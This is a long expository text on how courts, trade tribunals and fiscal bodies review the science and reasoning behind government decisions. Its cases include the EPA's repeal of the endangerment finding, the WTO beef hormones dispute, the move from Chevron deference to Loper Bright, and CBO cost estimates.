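An agency's refusal to regulate is easier to challenge when the agency has formally denied a request. In 2003 the EPA denied a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, partly because it thought regulation might interfere with the president's climate diplomacy. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that these gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA could still decline to act, but its reasons had to concern whether the gases endanger the public, or why it could not reasonably judge whether they do, so it could not rely on diplomacy. In December 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and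 welfare. This endangerment finding became the basis for federal limits on greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles.

The Trump administration proposed to repeal the finding in August 2025, on legal and scientific grounds. Its scientific case relied on a report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited to criticize what it called the conventional narrative on climate change. Two environmental groups sued over the panel. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court declared in January 2026 that the working group had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory panels to hold open meetings, keep open records and be fairly balanced.

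The EPA published the repeal in February and also repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. By then it had dropped every scientific argument in its proposal, as Akin Gump's *EPA’s Rescission of GHG Endangerment Finding Sets Up a High‑Stakes Legal Fight* points out. It now argues that the Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile.

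Under *Chenery*, the government can't defend the repeal in court with the arguments it abandoned. But dropping them also helps the EPA, which no longer has to show that the climate scientists are wrong. Much of the case is now about what the Clean Air Act means, a question on which judges no longer defer to agencies. The Harvard program warns that if the courts accept the EPA's main argument, later administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act at all. A ruling that only found the science inadequate would have let a later EPA reconsider the evidence.

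The challengers still have arguments about the agency's reasoning. Hopkins (2026) describes one based on *FCC v. Fox* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy but must give a reasoned explanation, particularly if people have relied on the old one. The challengers say that removing a finding with so much scientific support requires a comparably rigorous justification. They also object that the claim of futility rests on modeling the EPA did after the public comment period closed. If so, outside experts had no chance to criticize it before the agency decided.

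The court has not yet ruled on any of this. On October 5, 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the repeal while the case continues, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). Some challengers had wanted the case paused until the EPA considered their requests to reopen the decision, but the court refused that too and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reported that the case was still pending on November 19. If it reaches the Supreme Court, the challengers will face a different bench from the one that decided *Massachusetts*. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* notes that none of the five justices in that majority remains, while three of the four dissenters do.

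### Replacing the advisers

The EPA has to explain itself only when it departs from its committee's advice, and the administrator who would have to give the explanation also chooses the committee. In March 2021 Michael Regan, the Biden administration's EPA administrator, dismissed all the members of the clean air committee, saying he was restoring the integrity of a process that the first Trump administration had damaged. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the whole committee again.

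The EPA's annual limit on fine particles shows how replacing advisers can change the advice an agency receives. Most members of the committee that served before 2021 supported keeping the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter, and the EPA kept it in 2020. After Regan dismissed the members in 2021, most of the new committee recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and the agency chose 9 in 2024. Both decisions followed the majority's advice on that limit, so neither administrator had to explain an important departure from it. New studies had also appeared, so the dismissals may not explain the whole change in the advice. But the law did not bar dismissing members without a stated cause, and the duty to explain departures from their advice did not prevent their dismissal. Plaintiffs have since asked judges to review a similar replacement of advisers on the federal vaccine panel.

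### Partisan votes and delay

The outcome of court review also depends on who the judges are. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein 2008) studied appeals court votes on decisions of the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. Democratic appointees were more likely to strike down conservative decisions as arbitrary, and Republican appointees were more likely to strike down liberal ones. The gap was widest when all three judges on a panel were appointees of the same party. The panels in *American Farm Bureau* and *Mississippi* were both mixed, and two of the three judges who ruled against the Bush administration's particle standard were Republican appointees. The pattern doesn't hold in every case, but an agency can't be sure the same explanation would survive before a different panel.

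In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the justices split 5–4 over the EPA's explanation of a plan to reduce ozone-forming pollution that drifts across state lines. The plan covered 23 states, but lower courts had temporarily removed 12 of them by blocking related EPA decisions. The majority suspended the plan because the agency had probably failed to explain whether its limits still made sense for the remaining states. Justice Amy Coney Barrett and the Court's three liberals dissented, arguing that nobody had raised this objection clearly enough during the comment period and that the EPA's method for setting the limits did not appear to depend on how many states took part. The majority may have found a real gap, but judges who closely read a record this large will usually find something the agency could have explained better, whether it followed its experts or overruled them.

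Critics also say that agencies respond to this risk by regulating less, which legal scholars call ossification. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst argued that the auto safety agency, after defeats in court, turned from writing safety standards to ordering recalls, which were easier to defend. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined the Interior Department's regulations from 1950 to 1990 and found that the department kept issuing many rules fairly quickly. It concluded that ossification was neither serious nor widespread. Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most rules are minor and attract no lawsuit, so the averages hide long delays in the few that matter most.

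Both sides could be right, since a department can issue hundreds of routine rules on time while one important rule takes a decade. Air standards are among the important rules, and the EPA took nine years to review the fine particle standard and eight to review the ozone standard, although the law allows five. Fear of litigation may have slowed the staff, who had to document every step. But environmental groups also sued and obtained court-approved deadlines that forced the EPA to finish both reviews.

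A successful challenge may not change an agency's decision immediately, or at all. In *American Farm Bureau*, the court found that the EPA had not justified its refusal on the record it had made, but the limit of 15 stayed in force until the agency replaced it with 12 almost four years later. No judge had found that 12 was the right limit. The EPA might have kept 15 if it had written a better defense of it, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission kept its order in 1947.

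## The WTO requirement that food safety rules rest on science

A government that blocks food imports on health grounds may have to defend its science before an international tribunal as well as in its own courts. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, took effect when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was established in January 1995. It covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases, additives and contaminants. Its drafters feared that governments, having agreed to cut tariffs, would use health rules to shelter their farmers instead. A member that thinks another is doing this can bring a case before a panel, usually of three people.

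The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements* reprints the SPS Agreement. The agreement's main rule, Article 2.2, requires governments to base health measures on scientific principles and not to maintain them "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.1 also requires them to base each measure on a risk assessment, which for food means evaluating the "potential for adverse effects" on health from substances or organisms in it. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally on the information it has, but the government must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time.

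Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to an international standard is presumed to comply with the Agreement. Article 3.3 lets a government protect its people more strictly than the standard would, either with a scientific justification or by setting its own level of protection under Article 5. The WTO's appeals court later called Article 3.3 "not a model of clarity" and held that a government needs a risk assessment either way.

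### How voluntary standards gained legal weight

For food safety, the Agreement uses the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the FAO and the World Health Organization set up in the 1960s. Scientists on a separate expert committee judge whether a substance is safe, but the Commission's member governments decide whether to adopt a standard. Adopted standards are voluntary, and a British minister told Parliament in October 1995 that Codex limits were "not binding on codex member countries" (Hansard, 1995).

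If Codex allows 10 micrograms of a drug per kilogram of beef, a country that adopts the same limit is presumed to comply with WTO rules and needs no study of its own. A country that sets the limit at 2 loses this presumption and, if another member challenges it, needs a risk assessment that supports the stricter limit. The Codex limit doesn't enter national law by itself, so it lacks default force in the full sense, but it is the default in a trade dispute because it determines which governments need their own evidence.

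The presumption is equally strong whether a standard passed unanimously or by a few votes. In 1991 Codex declined to adopt limits for four growth hormones used in cattle. Resources' *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards* argued that the vote had legitimized a "fourth criterion" for judging a new technology, whether farmers need it, alongside safety, efficacy and quality. Codex considered the limits again in July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect. European countries wanted to wait for a scientific conference later that year, but their motion to adjourn failed by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report, the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

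At the same session, a similar motion to postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises milk yields, passed by 33 votes to 31. Those limits had still not been adopted in 2012. A few votes therefore decided which disputed hormone products would have an international standard.

The link to trade law seems to have changed Codex. *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Burkard 2017) describes the early Commission as a club of senior food safety officials who worked by consensus. After 1995, the prospect of trade disputes overshadowed its work, and it relied more on majority votes. In 2012 it adopted limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes livestock leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The ballot was secret, this time at the EU's request, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2012). Countries had more reason to fight over Codex standards once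 those standards carried legal weight, and a two-vote margin is weak evidence of scientific agreement.

### The beef hormones case

The European Community, which later became part of the European Union, restricted growth hormones in 1981, after reports in Italy linked hormones in veal to abnormal development in children. A 1988 directive banned the use of five hormones to fatten cattle, and the 1981 law already covered a sixth. The ban applied to European farmers as well as imports. The United States, where the hormones were legal and common, tried to challenge the ban under the older trade rules, but Europe could block the procedure. In 1989 the United States imposed 100 percent duties on about $93 million of European goods without international approval.

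The WTO's procedure was harder to block. The United States and Canada brought cases in 1996, and a panel ruled for them the following year. Europe appealed to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members, three of whom hear each case. In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the Appellate Body rejected much of the panel's reasoning but still found against the ban.

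The panel had held that governments must make their rules "conform to" Codex standards or carry the burden of justifying the difference. The Appellate Body replied that this would turn recommendations into binding norms, which the members had never agreed to. It held that a complaining country must first make a plausible case, even against a government that has departed from Codex. It also refused to require a minimum level of risk, and it allowed governments to rely on qualified scientists who disagreed with the majority. Because the relevant risk was the one in "the real world where people live and work and die", a government could also consider whether farmers would misuse a drug and inspectors would fail to notice.

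Europe lost because it had no study that supported its ban. Several of the reports it cited, including one from 1982 by its own scientific committees, had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Others linked hormones to cancer in general but had not examined residues in meat. One of the panel's experts, Dr. Lucier, put the added risk at between zero and one in a million, but he had not studied such residues either. The judges thought Europe's concern about misuse was legitimate, but Europe had never properly assessed that risk. Europe had also invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before the science is certain. The Appellate Body held that the principle could not replace a risk assessment, and Europe had chosen not to rely on Article 5.7.

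Europe also lost on the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, even though the panel had almost no evidence about its safety. Codex had no standard for it, and the United States and Canada declined to submit their own safety assessments because the data were confidential.

Europe missed its May 1999 deadline and kept the ban. In July, the WTO authorized the United States to retaliate against US$116.8 million of European exports a year, and Canada against C$11.3 million. The European Commission's *WT/DS48* gives the same figures. The United States, which had asked for $202 million, put 100 percent duties on goods such as Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard.

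In the override-cost model, the amount the arbitrators set was the price of ignoring the science. They based it on exporters' lost beef sales, so it would have been the same whether the ban had no evidence behind it or narrowly failed the test. It was less than 0.1 percent of the EU's sales to the United States. Cheese makers paid much of it, although they had no say over the beef ban.

### A lighter review of the science

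After its defeat, the EU commissioned the evidence it had lacked. The preamble to its next directive, available on EU Monitor, records that officials asked the United States, Canada and the industry for data and that a scientific committee reported in April 1999. The committee concluded that one hormone, oestradiol, could cause cancer and that there was too little data on the other five to set a safe limit. In 2003 the EU made the ban on oestradiol permanent and the ban on the others provisional, this time relying on Article 5.7. It then argued that it had complied and that the sanctions should end.

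The dispute that followed, *Continued Suspension*, was partly about who had advised the panel. Under Article 11.2, a panel facing scientific questions should consult experts, whom it chooses after talking to both sides. In the first case, Europe had objected to how the panel selected and used its experts, but the Appellate Body found nothing wrong. The parties had agreed on the procedure, and the experts included nationals of each. In the second case, two of the experts had worked on the international assessments that the EU's new studies disputed. The Appellate Body ruled in October 2008 that appointing them had compromised the panel's independence, because the two experts were in effect judging criticism of their own work.

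In 2008 the Appellate Body also told panels to review the science less intrusively. In 1998 it had rejected both a fresh inquiry and total deference and asked for an "objective assessment of the facts", a phrase that gave panels little guidance. It had also found that the first panel misquoted Lucier and misdescribed other experts' views on misuse, but it let the findings stand because the errors were not deliberate. Under the 2008 test, a panel doesn't decide whether a government's risk assessment is correct. It checks that the scientific basis for the measure comes from a qualified and respected source, even if that source holds a minority view, that the reasoning is coherent, and that the results support the measure. American courts review an agency's reasons in much the same way. Cai's *Between Intensive Care and the Crematorium* calls the standard of review an expression of the balance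 of power between nations and the WTO, and the 2008 test moved that balance toward the nations.

The ruling weakened the Codex default as well. The Appellate Body said that an international standard does not prove that the evidence is sufficient, so a government can still use Article 5.7 if new research casts doubt on older conclusions.

Both sides claimed to have won. The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* reported that the EU welcomed the reversal of the panel's findings against its new directive. *WTO’s Appellate Body Vindicates Continued U.S. Imposition of Sanctions* (2008), from the Office of the US Trade Representative, stressed that the sanctions could stay. The Appellate Body had not decided whether the revised ban was lawful, and told the parties to start another case to settle the question.

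In a May 2009 memorandum with the United States, the EU agreed to admit 20,000 tonnes of high-quality beef a year duty-free, and later 45,000, if the cattle were raised without the hormones. In return, the United States agreed to reduce its sanctions and then lift them, which it did in 2011. But the quota was open to other countries, and Australian and South American exporters took a growing share of it. After American ranchers complained, a 2019 agreement reserved part of the quota for the United States, rising to 35,000 tonnes over seven years, again without requiring the EU to accept hormone-treated beef.

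### Protectionism or public choice

Supporters of the SPS Agreement say it exposes protectionism, because a government with a bad motive will struggle to produce a good study. Some cases fit this claim. Australia banned fresh Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases but let in bait herring and live ornamental fish that posed at least as great a risk. The Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. In 2010, under the more lenient test, it also ruled against Australia's restrictions on New Zealand apples because the risk assessment did not support them.

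The hormones ban fits less well. The case exposed a lack of evidence for the ban, but the Appellate Body did not accept that its real purpose was to protect European beef producers. The panel had found that Europe discriminated against imports, partly because it allowed two antibacterial drugs that made pigs grow faster. The Appellate Body agreed that treating these drugs differently from the hormones was unjustified, but it overturned the finding of discrimination. European farmers had to obey the ban too. According to Parlementaire Monitor, foreign producers could still sell to Europe if they raised untreated animals separately.

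Critics say a tribunal overruled a public that did not want to take the risk. The European Parliament had asked for the total ban to continue, according to the 1996 directive on EUR-Lex. After the panel's ruling, the environmental law group Earthjustice objected in *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization* that food companies had extensive influence over Codex and that most countries would now have to adopt its standards. The second objection was a fair reading of the panel's ruling, but the Appellate Body rejected that part of the ruling a few months later.

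The critics are right that the Agreement excludes some public preferences. Many Europeans may have objected to hormones because they seemed unnatural or served only to make beef cheaper. Neither reason counts under Article 5.1, so a government whose voters hold these views has to present their objection as a health risk. But the Agreement is more permissive about health risks than the critics suggest. It lets a country refuse even a tiny risk, as long as some respectable study shows that the risk exists. Since 2008, a determined government with a large research budget has probably been able to meet that test, though a poor one may find it easier to adopt the Codex limit.

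After losing the case, the EU took a third option and kept the ban while accepting the sanctions, so the tribunal never forced hormone-treated beef on Europeans. A small country that depends on one export market might not have been able to hold out as long.

### Enforcement without an appeals court

Even retaliation is now difficult to obtain through the WTO. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in December 2019 and its last member a year later. The USTR argued in 2020 that Americans should not have to submit to rules imposed by "three individuals sitting in Geneva", much the same objection that Europeans had raised over beef. Panels can still hear cases, but the WTO cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and it cannot authorize retaliation without an adopted report. A government that loses can therefore block retaliation indefinitely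 by appealing, because the Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeal.

The EU, Canada and some other members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, so a Canadian complaint about European beef rules could still end in a binding decision. An American complaint might not end in one, because the United States has not joined the agreement.

The United States no longer has to win a case before it retaliates, however. USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* lists the beef dispute as pending. The EU still bans the hormones, and it kept its food safety rules out of the tariff deal it struck with President Trump in July 2025. EU governments gave that deal final approval in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). The deal sets a 15 percent duty on most European exports to the United States,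 and no panel had to examine the science before it was imposed. The duty covers far more trade than the hormones sanctions did.

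## Judicial deference to agencies from Chevron to Loper Bright

In 1984 the US Supreme Court limited how closely judges could question an agency's reading of a statute, much as the WTO's 2008 test limited how closely trade panels could question a government's science. Congress often writes regulatory laws in general terms and leaves an agency to apply them. When someone challenges the agency's reading in court, the judge can choose the reading that seems best or defer to the agency by accepting its reading. For forty years the Supreme Court required deference in a wide range of cases.

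The rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. Under the Clean Air Act, states with polluted air had to require permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. In 1981 the EPA allowed states to treat a whole plant as one source, as if it sat under a bubble. A company could then install a dirtier boiler without a permit if it offset the added emissions elsewhere in the plant. Environmentalists sued, arguing that each piece of equipment was a separate source.

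The Court upheld the EPA's rule and set out a two-step test. At step one, judges used the ordinary tools of legal interpretation to find out whether Congress had answered the precise question. If it had, its answer settled the case. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept, at step two, any "permissible" reading the agency offered, even if they would have chosen another. The agency's reading of an unclear statute therefore had default force in court.

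The justices reasoned that pollution law is technical and that the EPA had studied the question in detail. They also saw the choice between economic growth and cleaner air as a policy decision for agencies, which answer to voters through the president, rather than for federal judges, who are unelected. In later cases the Court relied mainly on the presumption that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a law that an agency administers, it wants the agency to resolve it.

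An older and weaker standard comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a dispute over whether workers at a meatpacking plant should get overtime pay for nights spent on call as firefighters. Under *Skidmore*, judges aren't bound by the agency's view but give it weight based on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. The Court reasoned that officials who administer a law gain experience that judges lack, even when Congress has not made their interpretations binding.

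### "Stationary source" under each standard

Suppose a judge thinks "stationary source" could mean either a whole plant or a single boiler, but that "boiler" is the slightly better reading. Under *Chevron*, the judge must still accept the EPA's plantwide reading because it is reasonable.

Under *Skidmore*, it is hard to predict whether the EPA would persuade the judge. The agency's detailed explanation would count in its favor. But it had changed its definition more than once, and it adopted this version soon after President Reagan took office with a promise to cut regulation.

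Under de novo review, in which a court gives the agency no deference, the EPA loses. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, the D.C. Circuit had ruled against the agency because it thought a bubble made no sense in a program meant to improve the air.

### How often agencies won

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013. The courts upheld 71 percent of them. Agencies won 77.3 percent of the time under *Chevron*, 56.0 percent under *Skidmore* and 38.5 percent under de novo review.

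These gaps probably overstate the doctrine's effect, because judges had some choice over which standard to apply. According to the Federalist Society's *Chevron Deference in the Circuit Courts*, the D.C. Circuit used *Chevron* in 88.9 percent of its administrative law cases and the Sixth Circuit in only 60.7 percent. Agencies won 93.8 percent of the cases that reached step two, so they must have won far less often when judges stopped at step one. A judge who disliked a rule could call the statute clear and avoid the step that required deference.

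*Deference Realities* (2026) compares how often agencies won in court across different periods. It used language models, trained on examples labeled by legal experts, to classify outcomes in about 500,000 published decisions going back to 1875. Agencies won about 60 percent of their cases in the appeals courts before 1937, when judges seldom deferred on questions of law, and about the same share under *Chevron*. In the study's closer analysis of the years around 1984, all but one of the estimates for the appeals courts ruled out a change as large as five percentage points, roughly the difference between two circuits picked at random.

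Steady win rates don't prove that *Chevron* had no effect, because an agency that expects deference may try bolder readings of the law and get more of what it wants without winning more often. The study checks results agency by agency, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. It explains the steady rates by arguing that courts lack the time to decide every regulatory question afresh, so they defer in routine cases whatever the doctrine, and that judges who care about a case can find a way around any standard.

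The doctrine may still have made judges' rulings less partisan. Barnett, Boyd and Walker, in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*, found that appeals court judges' politics influenced their decisions less when they applied *Chevron*, though some influence remained.

### The end of Chevron

By 2024 the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* for eight years. It had also made exceptions to the doctrine, most importantly for questions of great economic and political significance, where it expected Congress to give agencies power explicitly. In 2022 it used that principle to block a federal rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or regularly tested.

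The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), with six justices in the majority and three dissenting. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers the government placed on their boats. The Court agreed to hear only the question of deference.

Chief Justice Roberts based his opinion on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The Act prescribes lenient review of an agency's policy choices and factual findings, but not of its legal interpretations. Roberts also rejected the idea that ambiguity in a law gives an agency the authority to interpret it. Many ambiguities are accidental, he argued, and judges routinely resolve them in cases that involve no agency. In his view, a statute has a "single, best meaning" that judges must find, and agencies can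 share their expertise with the court in their arguments. He added that *Chevron* had never worked well because judges could not agree on how unclear a law had to be to count as ambiguous.

Justice Kagan replied that statutes sometimes leave questions unanswered, and someone then has to answer them. One of her examples was a law under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates any "protein" as a biological product. Whether a particular chain of amino acids qualifies is a question for chemists. Another was the Endangered Species Act, which protects "distinct" populations of a species. Biologists are better placed than judges to decide whether the western gray squirrels of Washington State are distinct from those elsewhere. She also pointed out that *Chevron* was only a presumption, which Congress could have reversed for any or all statutes but had not in forty years.

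The two sides disagree about whether choosing between two reasonable readings is a question of law or policy. Kagan has the stronger argument on what counts as a protein, where a dictionary is little help. But not all her examples depend on expertise. Congress ordered officials to restore the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon, and Kagan asked how many sightseeing flights that allows. Acoustics experts can measure the noise, but they have no special insight into how to weigh quiet against flights. The case for deference there is that officials are politically accountable.

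### What survives

Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term. For example, it exempted some home companions for elderly people from wage laws and told the labor secretary to define which ones. Words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" can also leave an agency room to choose. Judges decide how far such a grant extends and then check that the agency used it rationally. They still review an agency's findings of fact leniently, and under *Skidmore* they may still give weight to its interpretation of a law if they find it persuasive. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* also stand, as does *Chevron*'s own approval of the EPA's "bubble" rule.

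One of Kagan's examples has since come up in court. In a 2025 case brought by the drugmaker Eli Lilly, a federal judge in Indiana held that courts decide what "analogous" means in the law on biological products, but can leave the FDA to decide whether a product is in fact comparable to a protein, which is a scientific question.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court showed how much deference agencies still receive. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The National Environmental Policy Act required a "detailed" statement of the environmental effects, and the Board published one of more than 3,600 pages. The statement did not fully analyze the extra drilling and refining that the line would make possible, and the D.C. Circuit threw out the approval.

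The justices reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that courts owe "substantial deference" to the predictive and scientific judgments an agency makes when preparing such a statement. The majority also decided, on its own reading of the law, that the Board did not have to study separate projects such as oil wells and refineries. The other three reached the same result on the narrower ground that the Board could not lawfully have rejected the railroad because of what it would carry.

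A *Harvard Law Review* commentary, *National Environmental Policy Act — Administrative Law — Agency Deference* (2025), objects that the Court could as easily have treated the meaning of "detailed" as a legal question and decided it without deference. Under *Chevron* this choice mattered less because agencies received some deference either way, but now it can decide a case. The objection is serious, although under any definition of "detailed" a judge would still have to decide whether 3,600 pages were enough. The relevant expertise was also limited, because the Court was deferring to a railroad regulator's decision to study less.

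### Results since 2024

Early counts disagree about how much *Loper Bright* has changed. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, studied federal decisions that cited the case in its first six months. In direct challenges to new rules, courts fully upheld the rule in six cases and blocked it, struck it down or sent it back to the agency in 31. Agencies did better defending orders, such as permits or penalties, winning 54 of 76 cases. Craig notes that many of the rules would have been vulnerable under the old law too, and several of the decisions concerned the same rule.

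The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* covers 91 cases from the first 14 months. Courts accepted the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57 percent. The results varied widely with how the judge described the statute:

| How the court treated the statute | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision had settled its meaning | 5 | 5 |
| Its meaning was clear | 19 | 4 |
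| It gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| It was ambiguous, and the court chose the best reading | 49 | 27 |

The Center, which favors strong regulation, contrasts the 57 percent with win rates above 70 percent under *Chevron*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) welcomes the drop as a sign that judges are again keeping agencies within the law. But part of the drop may come from the Center's choice of cases. It counted only those in which judges engaged seriously with *Loper Bright*, and these may be harder for agencies to win than the broader set that Barnett and Walker studied. A Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said that agencies' win rate had held steady at around 60 percent.

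*Skidmore* seems to have made little difference. Judges applied some part of it in 15 of the 49 cases in the table's last row, and agencies won eight of those 15, about the same rate as in the whole group. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* (2025) reports that appeals courts were already diverging on how much weight *Skidmore* gives an agency.

Courts have probably struck down some rules because *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference. In 2024 the FDA decided to regulate tests that a single laboratory designs and uses, after faulty results had led patients to get unnecessary treatment or miss treatment they needed. A federal judge struck down the rule in 2025, and the Trump administration did not appeal. Gluck and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, think a court might well have upheld the rule under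 *Chevron*, but overall they find only modest effects on health law so far.

### Scientists and political appointees

Both sides in *Loper Bright* described agencies as experts, but *Chevron* required judges to defer to the agency's official position, which is whatever its head adopts. The president appoints the head of an agency such as the EPA and can dismiss that person at will. Judges did not ask whether the agency's scientists agreed. In a 2001 article written when both were law professors, Kagan and David Barron argued that courts should defer only if the official Congress had given the power to had personally adopted the agency's reading of the statute. That rule would have favored political appointees over their staff.

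An agency's head could therefore claim deference for a reading that its scientific advisers opposed. In 2020 the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers narrowed their definition of "waters of the United States", the phrase that sets the reach of the Clean Water Act. The new definition excluded many wetlands, as well as streams that flow only after rain or snow. The EPA's Science Advisory Board had objected that the proposal conflicted with established science on how such waters affect rivers downstream. The agencies answered that the limit of federal power was a legal question that science could not settle, and invoked *Chevron*. A federal judge threw out the rule in 2021, after the Biden administration asked to reconsider it.

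*Chevron* also let presidents reverse each other's rules. Gluck and colleagues describe how the health department changed its rules on family planning grants under a law that does not mention abortion counseling. The department required clinics to offer abortion referrals from 2000, prohibited such referrals in 2019 and required them again in 2021. These reversals followed changes in control of the White House rather than reversals in medical knowledge.

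Such reversals were less common than the *Loper Bright* majority suggested. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) examined two decades of regulations that the D.C. Circuit had upheld under *Chevron* and found that agencies rarely abandoned the interpretation they had defended. Most regulations concern matters that no presidential candidate mentions, and on those matters the agency staff's view probably prevailed and was protected by *Chevron*. *Chevron* protected experts least on the most contested questions, where they were most likely to need it.

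*Loper Bright* doesn't transfer power to the scientists either, but it makes political reversals harder. Once a court has found the best meaning of a statute, a new administration cannot replace it with a different reading. Gluck and colleagues expect each side to race to court to get its own reading adopted first. The change also limits administrations that want to regulate less. Under *Chevron*, the EPA could have asked the D.C. Circuit to defer to its new claim that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with local or regional effects. It now has to persuade the judges that this is the best reading of the Act.

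## Budget forecasts and cost estimates by independent fiscal bodies

An independent fiscal body can only publish a number, whereas judges can strike down an agency's rule. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills before the US Congress but cannot stop them, and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the public finances but cannot stop a budget. Unusually, a 2010 American law let a forecast by Medicare's chief actuary trigger spending cuts. A fiscal body's number normally matters because of how others respond to it. In Congress, an unfavorable estimate can raise the number of votes a bill needs. In Britain, an unfavorable forecast can show that the chancellor is about to break the government's own borrowing rule, and investors may then charge the government more to borrow.

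### From a bill to a point of order

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 so that it would no longer depend on the president's budget office for figures. Once a committee approves a bill, the CBO estimates how it would change federal spending, usually over ten years. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimates how it would change tax revenue. Both compare the bill with a baseline, a projection of what would happen without it. The resulting estimate, called a score, does not include a recommendation.

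A cost estimate gains legal force through a point of order, a member's objection that a bill breaks the chamber's rules. Some of these objections depend on what the estimate shows, and others apply when an estimate is missing. For example, the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points of Order* lists one against taking up a committee's bill before the CBO has estimated the costs of any mandates it contains.

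The best-known examples come from the Byrd rule, which applies to reconciliation bills. These bills carry out a budget plan and can pass the Senate by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) describes six tests. Among other things, a provision must change spending or revenue in a way that isn't "merely incidental" to some other purpose, and a committee's part of the bill can't add to the deficit in any year after the period the budget plan covers. If a senator objects and the presiding officer agrees, usually on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, the offending text is removed and the rest of the bill remains. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

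Senators raised 83 such objections between 1985 and 2022 and won 73 of them at least in part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process*. The Senate rejected 60 of 69 attempts to waive the rule. These counts exclude provisions that committees removed beforehand, after private sessions with the parliamentarian that staff call the "Byrd bath".

A provision can be dropped even when the CBO estimates that it would have a large budgetary effect. In 2021 the CBO estimated that a $15 minimum wage would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, but the parliamentarian advised that its budgetary effects were merely incidental, and Senate Democrats left it out of their bill.

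Pay-as-you-go rules apply after a bill has passed. Under a 2010 statute, if a year's new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit on balance, the president must order automatic cuts to Medicare and some other programs. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans' Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* put the Medicare cuts the 2025 tax law would trigger at half a trillion dollars. The statute makes automatic cuts the default, but through 2025 Congress cancelled or postponed them every time they came due.

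### The 2017 health care estimates

In 2017 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Their budget plan required savings, so the Senate needed an estimate before it could act. In March the CBO estimated that the House bill would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years and leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. The House passed an amended version in May without waiting for a new estimate, but its leaders held the bill back from the Senate until the CBO confirmed that it still saved money. The CBO now projected $119 billion in deficit reduction and 23 million more people uninsured.

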